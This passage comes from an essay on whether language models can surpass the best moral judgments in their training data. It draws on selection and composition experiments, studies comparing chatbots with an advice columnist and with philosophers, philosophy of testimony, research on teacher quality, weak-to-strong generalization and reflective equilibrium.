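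Meeting the condition does not guarantee that the imitator will do better than the best source. If the doctor were better than the lawyer at law as well as medicine, and wrote more about both, the average would be positive. But the imitator would still do worse than the doctor, because every answer it took from the lawyer would lower its expected score.

### Why selection stops at the best answer

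On any single question, an exact imitator's score is a weighted average of its sources' scores, so it cannot be higher than the best of them. Averaging over all the questions gives a new limit:

R(f̄) ≤ average over *x* of max r(*i*, *x*)

Proposition 1 set the limit at the score of the best single source. With selection, the limit is the score of someone who could consult the best source for each question. This second limit is never lower than the first and is often much higher.

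A majority vote among sources with fixed answers can't pass the higher limit either, because the winning answer is always one that a source gave. In the earlier example of A, B and C, neither majority voting nor perfect selection could get question 7 right, because all three sources got it wrong. Sharpening can correct a source who answers partly at random, such as the distracted teacher, but the right answer is already in her data. To give a right answer that no source has given, a learner has to compose it from other things the sources said, get new input, or make a lucky guess.

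### Sources that keep to their expertise

To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided about 54,500 invented facts into 5,000 subjects. Each simulated source knew only 1% of the facts in one set of experiments and 10% in another, and knew some subjects better than others. When a source wrote a paragraph, it included each relevant fact with probability

α*s* + (1 − α),

where *s* is the share of that subject the source had right. The number α measures how closely sources keep to their expertise. At α = 1, a source never writes about a subject it knows nothing about. At α = 0, it writes about everything equally.

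With enough sources, the model came close to perfect accuracy at both levels of knowledge, although no source knew more than about a tenth of the facts. Accuracy also rose consistently with α, but the experiments covered only values from 0.8 to 1. Even at 0.8, a source is five times as likely to include a fact from a subject it knows completely as one from a subject it knows nothing about. The results show that selection works when people mostly keep to what they know, but the experiments didn't test how well it works when people comment freely on everything.

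Abreu and colleagues propose selection as the remedy when non-experts share misconceptions. The earlier example of ten people who each know a tenth of a subject shows how much this could help. A misconception shared by the nine non-experts left the right answer with only 46% of the data. If the expert writes five times as much about her tenth as each of the others does, the right answer's share rises to 61% and the sharpened learner gets it right. Just over 1.8 times as much would be enough.

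### Facts that no source knew

The same researchers tested composition with questions that require two facts. Suppose one source knows that the fictional Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider heads the government there. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, but a learner that has read both could work it out.

In this experiment, each source knew one subject and wrote nothing false. Abreu and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.2, an open language model from Meta, on six million paragraphs of single facts. They also gave it up to 80,000 combined facts whose halves both came from one source's subject, to teach it how such questions work. They then tested it on about 65,000 combined facts that no source knew, because their halves came from different subjects.

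A crude shortcut, such as always naming the person who most often appears as a head of government, would score about 20%. The model scored 34%. It reached 37% when the researchers reworded the single facts in several ways, and over 60% when it could write down the intermediate step (Galadron Abyss) before answering. Some of its answers were therefore better than any in its data, since no source could have given them. But 34% is a modest score for a model that recalled the single facts almost perfectly, because those facts together determine every answer.

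Accuracy rose steadily with the number of combined facts in the training data, and Abreu and colleagues offer an explanation based on simplicity. A learner could memorise each combined fact as its own entry. Or it could store only the single facts and look up two in a row, which takes one entry for each single fact plus a fixed amount of space for the extra step. Once the combined facts outnumber the single facts by more than that amount, composition is the simpler solution. A learner that prefers simple solutions should then adopt it and be able to answer combinations it has never seen.

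By this count, 80,000 combined facts should have been enough, unless the extra step took as much space as about 25,000 entries, but the model got two-thirds of the test questions wrong. Abreu and colleagues present the argument as a source of intuition, and their result suggests it is a poor guide to how much a real model will compose.

Writing down the intermediate step helps because it turns composition into selection. One source can answer where Glimmerhold died, and another can answer who governs Galadron Abyss. The model only has to recall each answer in turn to reach a final answer that no single source could have given.

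### Composing without writing anything down

Models often fail to combine facts they know when they have to answer immediately. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models recalled up to 97% of single facts, such as a person's birthday, but answered only 1 or 2% of questions such as when someone's friend was born. Adding combined facts about some of the people raised accuracy on new questions about those people to as much as 76%, but accuracy stayed at 1 or 2% for people who had appeared only in separate facts. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

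Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, report a similar failure in a standard transformer, the usual design for a language model. It answered almost none of the questions whose intermediate step had never appeared in a combined training example. Two of their modified designs answered such questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. Under ordinary training, in which the model learns to predict every token, accuracy on these questions rose and then fell, although the model could still recall both facts.

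Larger models trained on ordinary text do better, so the near-total failure of the small models isn't a general limit on language models. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including GPT-4o failed to combine two newly learned invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked questions about real facts only, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions correctly without writing out any reasoning. A chatbot can also usually write out its steps before it answers, which avoids much of the problem.

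Writing out the steps would not be enough to answer the earlier question about fishing for fun. Only C accepts that the hook hurts the fish, so a model that adopted the most common view in its data would accept this only if C wrote more about fish than A and B combined. Without that, or some other reason to trust C, the model would reason correctly from a false premise. Composition can take a learner past the best answer in its data, but the learner often has to select the right pieces first.

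Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled setting is limited and encourage others to test their ideas in more realistic ones. They invented the facts and fixed the answers in advance, and every combined question depends on a known pair of facts. They also say their framework does not capture "skill discovery". They don't define the term, but it presumably covers finding something that no combination of the sources' knowledge contains, as question 8 in the earlier example requires.

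### Do people write most about the moral questions they understand best?

Selection by volume would work in ethics only if people wrote most about the moral questions they understand best. Sometimes they probably do. A palliative care nurse has more reason than most people to write about when to stop treatment, and she has seen what the decision means for patients and their families. A wheelchair user is likely to know more than other people about access to public buildings, and to write more about it.

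But people also write about moral questions because they are angry, the subject is in the news, or they have something to lose. Slaveholders, for example, could defend slavery in print far more easily than enslaved people could attack it. When those with the worst judgment about a question write the most about it, that question counts against the average in Theorem 2.1. The imitator is then like the learner in the table above whose doctor writes mainly about law and whose lawyer writes mainly about medicine. That learner scored 58%, worse than either source.

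Editors and readers make this less likely in medicine. A newspaper that wants an article about a disease can look for a doctor and check her qualifications. No comparable qualification exists for writing about how much people owe to strangers or whether a white lie is wrong, so almost everyone feels entitled to do it. This may be good for moral debate, but it weakens the link between how much people write and how well they judge.

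### Can a learner tell who is the better moral judge?

A learner would not have to rely on volume if it could recognise good moral judges in some other way. But it is hard to say what would count as a good track record in ethics without an agreed set of correct answers.

MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics, avoided the problem of combining different people's judgments by learning from only one professional ethicist. She considered cases such as a patient who refuses treatment, rated how strongly each possible response bore on four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just), and marked the response she thought right. The program then searched for a rule that fitted all her verdicts. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that such a program cannot learn from two trainers who disagree, so it can only approximate the advice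 of the ethicist who trained it. Somebody still has to choose that ethicist, and ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and whole ethical frameworks. *Limitations of Computational Morality* adds that supporters of artificial moral experts assume moral expertise is possible, which they still have to establish.

Asking the public to identify the experts may not help. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) collected analyses of twelve invented situations from professional philosophers and people without philosophical training. They then asked 586 members of the public to compare the analyses in pairs on five questions, including who had better identified the morally important features and who had drawn the clearer conclusion. Philosophers did not do significantly better than laypeople on any question. On average, 73% of the raters who saw the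 same pair agreed on the winner, so they were not choosing at random.

Philosophical training may not make people better at these tasks, or it may make them better in ways that members of the public do not recognise. Kilov and colleagues may also have narrowed the gap by using only the best answer from each group for each situation. Whichever explanation is right, a model trained on these ratings would have no basis for giving philosophers' answers more weight than anyone else's.

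A learner has better prospects when a moral disagreement depends on facts. Biologists can help answer whether a hook hurts a fish, and a learner can select their answer the way it selects a doctor's. This could correct many moral judgments, because false beliefs about consequences often lead people to bad verdicts. But the biologists' answer will not settle how much the fish's pain matters compared with the angler's pleasure. Checking a person's moral views for contradictions helps somewhat, because at least one of the contradictory views must be wrong, but it can miss serious mistakes in views that are consistent.

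### A chatbot against an advice columnist

The best-known comparison of a language model with a moral expert is a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues. They asked GPT-4o for advice on dilemmas from The Ethicist, an advice column that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah writes for the New York Times Magazine. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports that 900 people recruited online rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the study used 50 dilemmas, and the raters found no significant difference in nuance. In an earlier experiment by the same team, raters also preferred a GPT model to ordinary people, though by small margins.

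If these ratings measured the quality of the advice, they would be evidence that a model can beat one very good source. They would not show that it beats the best answer anyone has given to each dilemma, because the raters saw only the model's advice and Appiah's. The ratings also may not measure quality. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, told Scientific American that someone who reads a question and its answers quickly may have trouble accepting a conclusion that Appiah reached after long thought. He saw no reason to trust the average verdict of such raters over Appiah's judgment.

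Marcus's objection is strongest where good advice is something readers do not want to hear. Most of a slaveholder's neighbours in 1800 would probably have given poor ratings to a columnist who advised him to free his slaves. Ratings from ordinary readers measure what those readers prefer, which need not be the best advice.

Readers may also be responding to a model's writing style. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether GPT-4 or a person had written them, and they preferred GPT-4's. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that style explains the preference. Undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, so the raters were not comparing GPT-4 with a practised writer like Appiah.

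Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch dealt with several of these problems in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026). They also used The Ethicist, but gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example so that its style would resemble his. They chose 20 dilemmas that appeared after the model's release, whereas some of the dilemmas in Dillion's study may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Their raters included 17 experts in ethics, among them academics, pastors and a rabbi.

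| Raters | Share of choices that favoured GPT-4's advice over Appiah's |
|---|---|
| People recruited online | 59.6% |
| Ethics experts | 55.5% |
| MBA students | 51.3% |
| All raters | 57% |

Raters who compared advice from GPT-4 and Appiah side by side, without knowing who had written which, chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. The preference was statistically significant among people recruited online but not among the experts or the students. The experts chose GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, but there were only 11 of them, so the result is compatible with a clear preference for either adviser. When other raters scored single pieces of advice for usefulness on a seven-point scale, Meincke and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-4 and Appiah.

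A draw with Appiah is consistent with the claim that a learner cannot do better than its best source, because a good enough imitation of Appiah would also draw with him. Terwiesch told Scientific American that GPT-4 had read many of Appiah's earlier columns and had "learned to pretend to be Dr. Appiah". The online raters' preference is some evidence that the model did more than match him, but only by a standard that depends on what those readers like.

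### Considerations that only one side raised

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas, each with a philosopher's list of points that a good analysis should cover. Earlier tests had asked models to analyse the dilemmas and checked their answers against the lists. Zhu and Lazar instead asked the models to write such lists themselves, so that models and philosophers had the same task. They did not ask readers which answer they preferred.

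On 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points, weighted by importance, compared with about 70% for the models' ordinary answers. Much smaller models did nearly as well with lists, at 81.2% to 86.2%. But this measure cannot show a model doing better than the philosophers, since a perfect score would mean only that it had thought of everything they did.

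Zhu and Lazar therefore also counted the points that appeared on only one side. They counted a point only if both a numerical comparison of wording and a separate reading by GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, indicated that the other side had missed it. They chose 100 dilemmas in which the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own. Across these dilemmas and 11 models, they found 5,748 points that only a model had raised and 2,542 that only the philosopher had raised, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. A point that separated the philosopher from several models was counted once for each model. On average, a model's list for one dilemma had about five points that the philosopher's lacked, and lacked about two that the philosopher's had.

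In one dilemma, a music journalist must decide whether to write an admiring article about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the philosopher's list mentioned that another journalist might write the article anyway and that the rest of the band might be blameless. Only GPT-5.4's list mentioned that the journalist's lifelong devotion to the band could bias the decision, and that the journalist could consult an editor.

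List length explains part of the models' lead. In a separate sample of dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 points for each, compared with about 23 for the philosophers, and a longer list has more room for points the other lacks. GPT-5.4 also had the highest ratio, 4.44 to 1, in a comparison where it was one of the two judges. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose lists were about as long as the philosophers', had a ratio of 1.63 to 1, so length and favouritism in judging probably do not explain the whole difference.

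Of the points that only the models raised, 2,559, or nearly half, concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as taking concrete steps or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Zhu and Lazar accept that some philosophers would not count these as moral considerations. The philosophers raised slightly more points of their own about consequences and harm than the models did (917 to 878), but fewer about duties, rights and autonomy (237 to 397). Nobody checked how important the extra points were, and a good moral judge may leave out a true but minor consideration on purpose.

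The study compared each model's list with one philosopher's, so even if every extra point were good, it could test only whether a model can go beyond a single source. Many other people may know a point that this philosopher missed. For example, journalists routinely consult an editor about a conflict of interest. A model that successfully selected such points from thousands of writers could produce a fuller list than any one of them without including anything new. To test whether models can go beyond the best answer in their data, researchers would need to compare the lists with what many people from many backgrounds had said about similar cases.

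The dilemmas in MoReBench also make it easy to identify which details matter morally. In an experiment with twelve dilemmas from published collections, Kilov and colleagues found that six models, released in 2024 and early 2025, did at least as well as laypeople on every question the raters considered. They then wrote new stories that mixed the morally important details with irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded language. On these, three of the six models did significantly worse than laypeople at identifying what mattered. A person who writes up a dilemma has already decided which details belong in it, so a model that analyses it well is relying partly on that person's judgment.

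## Students who surpass their teachers

Some pupils come to know more than their teachers. Whether this counts against the circularity objection depends on how they do it, because a pupil may know more simply because she has read a better book. Some philosophers also hold that a pupil can never come to know more than her teacher by believing things because the teacher said them.

### Can a teacher pass on what she does not know?

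Philosophers call telling people things testimony. On the transmission view, testimony can only pass on knowledge that the speaker already has. Carter and Nickel's *On Testimony and Transmission* quotes Robert Audi's version: "I cannot (testimonially) give you knowledge that p without knowing that p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces much of the view's appeal to an analogy with memory. Supposedly, nobody can learn from a speaker what the speaker doesn't know, just as nobody can remember what they never knew.

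Jennifer Lackey's counterexample is Stella, a devout schoolteacher who believes in creationism. Stella admits that the scientific evidence is against creationism, and she thinks teachers should present what the evidence supports. So she consults reliable books and tells her fourth-grade class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her and now seem to know something that Stella does not, since knowing something requires believing it. Lackey concludes that hearers learn from a speaker's words rather than from the speaker's beliefs, a position that Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words* calls the "statement view" of testimony.

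Defenders of the transmission view reply that someone before Stella had the knowledge. Paul Faulkner accepts that Stella herself lacks it, but says that the children's knowledge comes from people further back, such as the biologists behind the books she read. The transmission view then needs only a small change, to require that someone in the chain of speakers has the knowledge, but not necessarily the last speaker.

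Carter and Nickel answer with a case in which none of the people who pass on a result know it to be true. Three physicists share a religious belief that would be false if a certain particle existed. One of them detects the particle in a well-run experiment and publishes the result without believing it. The other two repeat the experiment for the journal and confirm the result, but they don't believe it either. Stella, who shares their faith, then teaches the result to her physics class. Her pupils seem to be the first people in the chain to know that the particle exists. Tyler Burge responds that the chain knew collectively. Carter and Nickel suspect that this response is dogmatic, because people also learn from measuring instruments without supposing that the instruments know anything.

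In the evolution lesson, the pupils surpass their teacher but not the best opinion in her library. In the physics lesson, they go further and reach a true belief that none of their sources held. They can do this because the physicists' report contains an observation as well as opinions, which gives the pupils new input. A language model also learns from what people write rather than what they privately believe, which could help it with morality. A man who cheats on his taxes may still write on his blog that cheating is wrong.

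### How far a teacher's knowledge limits her pupils

Education has its own version of the claim that a learner cannot exceed what it learned from. A widely cited 2007 report by the consultancy McKinsey says that "the quality of an educational system cannot exceed the quality of its teachers". In *The Value of Smarter Teachers*, Hanushek, Piopiunik and Wiederhold quote this line and measure how much teachers' own skills matter. They compare the numeracy and literacy of the median teacher in each of 31 countries, taken from an international test of adults, with the maths and reading scores of about 490,000 school students.

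Students' maths scores were almost 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) higher where teachers' numeracy was one standard deviation higher. For reading, the figure was about 0.09. These effects accumulated over roughly ten years of school. If every country's teachers were as skilled as Finland's, the most skilled in the sample, the differences between countries' average scores would shrink by about a quarter.

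Countries that value education might have both better teachers and more helpful parents, which would produce the same pattern. To reduce this problem, Hanushek and colleagues also compared each student's maths and reading scores. Students did relatively better in the subject in which their country's teachers were relatively stronger. The skills of other professionals, such as managers and engineers, did not predict students' scores in the same way.

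In *The Lost Human Capital*, Bold, Filmer and colleagues (2017) studied primary schools in seven African countries, where many teachers know very little of what they teach. They tested pupils one to one, had teachers mark mock exam papers, and used the results to measure how many years of the school curriculum each person had mastered. After about three and a half years of school, the average pupil had mastered one and a half years of the curriculum. The average teacher had mastered about three and a half years, and just over a third had mastered two at most.

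An increase of one standard deviation in a teacher's knowledge raised her pupils' results by 0.09 standard deviations after a year, and about half of that gain lasted into the next year. Bold and colleagues estimate that if every teacher had mastered the lower secondary curriculum, pupils would have gained between 0.67 and 0.84 of a year of learning by the end of their fourth year, about a third of the gap between what they had learned and what they should have learned.

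Other estimates for Africa vary. *Africa's Skill Tragedy* puts the effect of one standard deviation of teacher knowledge at only 0.04 standard deviations. *Teacher quality and cross-country differences in learning in francophone Sub-Saharan Africa* (2023) finds a large effect and attributes 37% of the variation in average achievement between countries to teachers' subject knowledge. In South Africa, pupils whose teachers scored 100 points higher scored only 4.7 points higher in maths and 7.1 in reading, according to TimesLIVE's *SA teachers battling with simple math* (2011).

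All these studies find that pupils depend on what their teachers know, but dependence doesn't imply a limit. A sprinter's times may depend heavily on how much her coach knows, and she can still run faster than her coach. If a teacher's knowledge were purely a limit, raising it would help only the pupils who had already reached it. But in Bold and colleagues' data, better-informed teachers produced better pupils even though the average pupil was about two years of curriculum behind the average teacher. Even the largest estimated gain, 0.84 of a year, would leave the average pupil well below what today's average teacher knows. Knowledgeable teachers seem to help mainly by teaching better, perhaps because they explain more clearly and notice more mistakes.

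Averages cannot rule out that teachers' knowledge limits a few of the best pupils. In Togo the average maths teacher had mastered less than two years of the curriculum, so an able child there might learn everything her teacher could teach. But Bulawayo24's *SA grade 6 pupils outperforming their teachers in maths* (2013) reports research by Nicholas Spaull of the University of Stellenbosch, who found that some South African eleven- and twelve-year-olds scored higher than their own teachers in maths tests. Pupils often did not need to know much maths to do this. In *Nic Spaull on one key factor behind the academic bankruptcy of many South African schools*, Spaull cites a survey in which only 32% of the country's Grade 6 maths teachers had the desired knowledge of the subject, compared with 90% in Kenya.

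A child who outscores her teacher on one test may have been lucky, or she may have learned from a textbook, an older brother or last year's teacher. These cases suggest that a pupil can exceed her current teacher, but they don't show that she has exceeded the best of everyone who taught her.

### Verdicts, reasons and methods

How far a pupil can get also depends on what her teacher gives her. A teacher whose class is learning to multiply large numbers can give the pupils answers, such as 23 × 17 = 391. She can also explain why an answer is right, teach the procedure for finding it, set new problems, or mark the pupils' work.

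A pupil can surpass her teacher by applying the method she was taught more accurately than the teacher does. If a sum takes five steps and the teacher slips on one step in ten, the teacher gets 0.9⁵, or 59%, of sums right. A pupil who slips on one step in fifty gets 0.98⁵, or 90%, right. The pupil can also use the method on sums the teacher has never tried.

A pupil who sees only the teacher's answers is worse off, because she must guess the procedure from examples, 41% of which are wrong. If the errors are random, she may still work it out, much as Simon learned a regular grammar from his parents' inconsistent signing. But if the teacher always forgets to carry, all the answers fit the same wrong procedure, and nothing in them reveals the mistake. Had the teacher explained what carrying is for, a sharp pupil could have noticed that the teacher's practice contradicts the explanation.

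Moral verdicts have the same weakness. Suppose that whether an act is wrong depends on three facts: whether it harmed someone, whether that person agreed to it, and whether anyone lied. These facts combine into eight kinds of case, and each kind could be wrong or acceptable, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. A child who has heard verdicts on five of the eight kinds still has eight rules to choose from. Each of the three remaining kinds is wrong under four of those rules and acceptable under the other four, but one sentence of explanation could settle which rule is correct.

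A reason can also apply to more cases than the person who gives it intends. A mother tells her son he must not read his sister's diary, because it is private and his sister hasn't agreed. Her verdict covers only the diary, but her reason applies equally to her habit of reading her son's messages, which she has never thought of as wrong. If he points this out, he has used her own principle to reach a conclusion she denies. She may reply that parents are a special case, and they can then argue about whether that is true.

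Setting problems and correcting attempts requires even less of a teacher. A professor can give a doctoral student a question that no one has answered, and a diving coach can see what went wrong in a dive that she could never perform herself. Judging is often easier than doing, so a pupil can overtake a teacher who corrects her. But the correction is only as good as the teacher's judgment. A father who scolds his daughter for befriending a child of a lower caste is also correcting her, and if she was right before, accepting his correction makes her own judgment worse.

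Delphi's moral training consisted largely of verdicts, and the ratings used in the last stage of a chatbot's training are mostly verdicts too. But a general-purpose model is also trained on a large part of what people have published, which includes arguments, worked examples, objections and replies. The view that a moral learner gets only a poll of its teachers' opinions therefore fits Delphi much better than it fits a general-purpose model.

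### Learning virtue the way one learns Greek

Morality may be a special case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a friend's word clearly justifies believing that a taco truck is open, but it is far less clear that it justifies believing that eating the truck's carne asada is wrong. Someone who accepts a moral verdict only because a friend said so seems to be missing something, even if the verdict is correct.

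Plato discussed the difficulty in two dialogues. In the *Protagoras*, Socrates doubts that anyone can teach virtue, and remarks that the statesman Pericles did not pass his on to his sons. Protagoras, a professional teacher, replies that everyone teaches it. Parents, nurses, schoolmasters and the laws correct a child from the time it can understand speech, so asking who teaches virtue is like asking who teaches Greek. To explain why good men can have disappointing sons, he imagines a city that could survive only if everyone played the flute. Its citizens would teach one another freely. The best players would be those with the most talent, whoever their fathers were, and even the worst would play well compared with someone who had never learned.

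On this account, students often surpass their teachers. When everyone gets much the same teaching, the differences between people come mostly from what they bring to it.

Learning morality differs from learning Greek when the whole community agrees. A child can correct one parent's irregular grammar by listening to other speakers. If every Greek speaker uses a word in a certain way, that is what the word means, so there is no error to correct. But a moral view that every Greek speaker holds, such as the view that some people are slaves by nature, can still be false, and the community will teach it to its children.

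In the *Meno*, Socrates gives more examples of good men whose sons fell short. Themistocles had his son taught to throw a javelin while standing upright on a horse, yet no one ever said that the son was as good or wise as his father. Socrates suggests that such statesmen had true opinions about what to do but no knowledge. In practice a true opinion is as good a guide as knowledge, but it tends to slip away until its owner works out why it is true. He says this lack of knowledge is also why the statesmen couldn't make others like themselves.

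A few famous families are weak evidence, and a son who fails to match his father does not show that no son could surpass him. But these cases do suggest that living with a good judge is not enough to make someone a good judge.

Modern psychologists have tested whether discussion improves moral reasoning. Lawrence Kohlberg ranked moral reasoning in six stages, from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. In *The Effects of Classroom Moral Discussion upon Children's Level of Moral Judgment* (1975), Moshe Blatt and Kohlberg had classes argue about moral dilemmas while the teacher highlighted arguments one stage above those most pupils used. These pupils advanced further than comparison groups and still had the advantage a year later. They had moved beyond the typical reasoning of their classmates, but the method relied on somebody voicing the better arguments, so the experiment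 doesn't show that pupils surpassed the best reasoner they heard.

In *The Effect of Peer and Adult-Child Transactive Discussions on Moral Reasoning* (1992), Ann Kruger had 48 girls, about eight years old, discuss two moral dilemmas with either another girl of the same age or their own mother. Afterwards, the girls who had talked with another child reasoned better than those who had talked with their mothers. If a partner's level of reasoning limited what a girl could learn, the mothers should have helped more. Perhaps a child argues with a friend but defers to her mother. The result does not show that any of the girls reasoned better than her mother.

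Evidence that a group can surpass its best member has to come from outside ethics. In *Why Peer Discussion Improves Student Performance on In-Class Concept Questions* (2009), Michelle Smith and colleagues had genetics students answer a question alone, discuss it with their neighbours and then answer a new question about the same idea. The students improved even in groups where nobody seems to have known the answer at the start, which suggests that discussion can produce a right answer that no one in the group already had.

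Students probably sometimes surpass their teachers on moral questions too, but this is much harder to demonstrate than in genetics, where experts can check the answers. Kohlberg's stages of moral development are based on the form of an argument rather than its conclusion, so two people at the same stage can reach opposite verdicts about the same dilemma. A student could therefore reach a higher stage and use her improved reasoning to defend a worse view. Carol Gilligan also argued that the ranking was biased because it favoured reasoning about rules and rights over reasoning about care.

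### Strong students with weak teachers

AI researchers study a version of the pupil who surpasses her teacher, which they call weak-to-strong generalization. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so researchers use a weak model in place of the human supervisor and test how well a stronger model can learn from it.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual procedure, which comes from Burns and colleagues' *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Researchers train a small model on correct answers to some task, and this becomes the teacher. The teacher then labels new examples, with mistakes, and a larger model trains on those labels. Finally, the researchers train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done with a perfect teacher. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

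(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the model trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its teacher would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

Burns and colleagues found that a model at the level of GPT-4 recovered a substantial part of the gap when its only supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2, which is several years older and far weaker. However, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that on an image-recognition test, students recovered a large share of the gap when the teacher was nearly as good as they could become, and steadily less as the teacher got worse.

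A student trained only to reproduce its teacher's labels can surpass the teacher because it reproduces them imperfectly. The teacher's correct labels follow a pattern, while many of its mistakes don't, so the student usually learns the pattern before it memorises the mistakes. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves, for a simple kind of model, that stopping the student's training early can filter out the teacher's noise and leave the student more accurate than the teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training the student for too long, and proves that under certain assumptions the student improves on the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

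A student's error can be much smaller than its teacher's. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse small artificial networks and find conditions in which the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher with an error of 0.1 would produce a student with an error of 0.01. They also find conditions in which the student does not improve on the teacher at all.

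Most of these theories give the student an advantage over its teacher, such as a larger network or an earlier stop in training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether a student can surpass its teacher without such an advantage, when both have the same capacity and follow the same training rule to completion. In its analysis, the number of fresh examples the teacher labels affects the outcome. When the student is the larger model, both this number and the student's size matter.

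All of this fails, as pooling independent errors does, when the teacher makes the same mistake consistently. Burns and colleagues studied how much students imitate such mistakes, and tried to reduce the imitation by adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. The term encourages the student to keep its own answer when it disagrees with the teacher, which helps only if the student is usually right.

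### Did the student already know?

One objection is that the strong model had already learned the task from the enormous amount of text it was trained on before it was given the teacher's labels. *Co-Supervised Learning* mentions the hypothesis that such a model needs no new abilities from the later training. If so, the labels only show the student which of its existing abilities to use.

*Trust Functions* (2026) reports figures that help test this from SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about how people are likely to act and feel in everyday situations. The teacher, a small open model called OLMo2-1B, answered 38.5% of the questions correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three options.

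| Student | Before training | Trained on the teacher's answers | Trained on correct answers | Gap recovered, starting from the teacher's score | Gap recovered, starting from the student's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B (same model as the teacher) | 38.5% | 46.5% | 45.8% | 110% | 110% |
| OLMo2-7B | 51.7% | 61.2% | 62.5% | 95% | 88% |
| OLMo2-13B | 62.2% | 67.0% | 70.3% | 90% | 59% |

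The objection is largely right about the bigger students. The 13B model was already almost 24 points ahead of its teacher before the teacher trained it, and the training added less than five more. By the 2023 measure, it would have recovered 75% of the gap without any training from its teacher. *Trust Functions* avoids this by measuring from the student's own starting score, which lowers the 13B model's recovery from 90% to 59%.

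But prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest student was the same model as its teacher and still gained eight points from training on the teacher's answers. It may have benefited from averaging over many noisy labels, or it may just have adapted to the format of the questions.

*Trust Functions* mainly proposes letting the student learn when to trust the teacher, which is a form of selection. In the most striking case, the student, Qwen3-14B, improved from 55.8% to 74.7% by learning from a teacher that scored 43.6%. Training on correct answers instead gave it 73.4%, so relying on the weak teacher did not lower its score. The teacher's labels can hardly have contained all the knowledge behind a gain of nearly 19 points, but they were enough to elicit it.

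SocialIQA tests whether a model understands people, which is different from judging well. For moral judgment, the people who rate a chatbot's answers are the closest equivalent of the weak teacher, and everything the chatbot learned from before they rated it is the equivalent of the student's earlier reading. Raters with mediocre moral judgment could therefore train a chatbot that judges better than they do, as long as what it has read contains better judgments and the raters' mistakes are irregular. If they mark down the better answer every time, training will steer the chatbot away from the better judgments it had already learned.

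## Reflective closure: what reasoning can reach from existing opinion

Reasoning might take a learner beyond the best judgments it has read, to conclusions nobody has written down. The closure version allows for this by setting the limit at whatever reflection could reach from the data without new experience. Where that limit lies depends on what counts as reflection.

### Deductive closure

The simplest kind of reflection is deduction. The deductive closure of a set of statements *A*, written Cn(*A*), is everything that follows logically from *A*. It has three properties:

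- *A* ⊆ Cn(*A*). The closure contains every statement in the starting set.
- Cn(Cn(*A*)) = Cn(*A*). Someone who has already drawn every conclusion gains nothing by reasoning from those conclusions again.
- If *A* ⊆ *B*, then Cn(*A*) ⊆ Cn(*B*). Adding statements never removes a conclusion.

A deductive closure can contain a great deal that nobody knows. In 1796 Carl Friedrich Gauss proved that a straightedge and compass are enough to draw a regular polygon with 17 sides. This follows from assumptions that Greek geometers had made two thousand years earlier, so it was already in the closure of their beliefs.

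Moral opinion raises a difficulty that geometry does not, because people contradict one another. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose a set of opinions contains both "fishing for fun is wrong" and "fishing for fun is not wrong". The first opinion implies that either fishing for fun is wrong or the moon is made of cheese. The second implies that fishing for fun is not wrong, so the moon must be made of cheese.

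Any large body of moral opinion contains contradictions, so its deductive closure contains every answer to every question. It is therefore trivially true that no learner could get outside that closure. A useful definition of closure needs a way to decide which opinions to give up.

### Reflective equilibrium

Most moral philosophers use a method called reflective equilibrium. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) traces the method to Nelson Goodman, who proposed it as a way to justify rules of inference. John Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics to support his theory of justice. A person starts with her opinions on a subject and looks for a few principles that would explain them. Where a principle and an opinion conflict, she changes one or the other, and continues until they fit.

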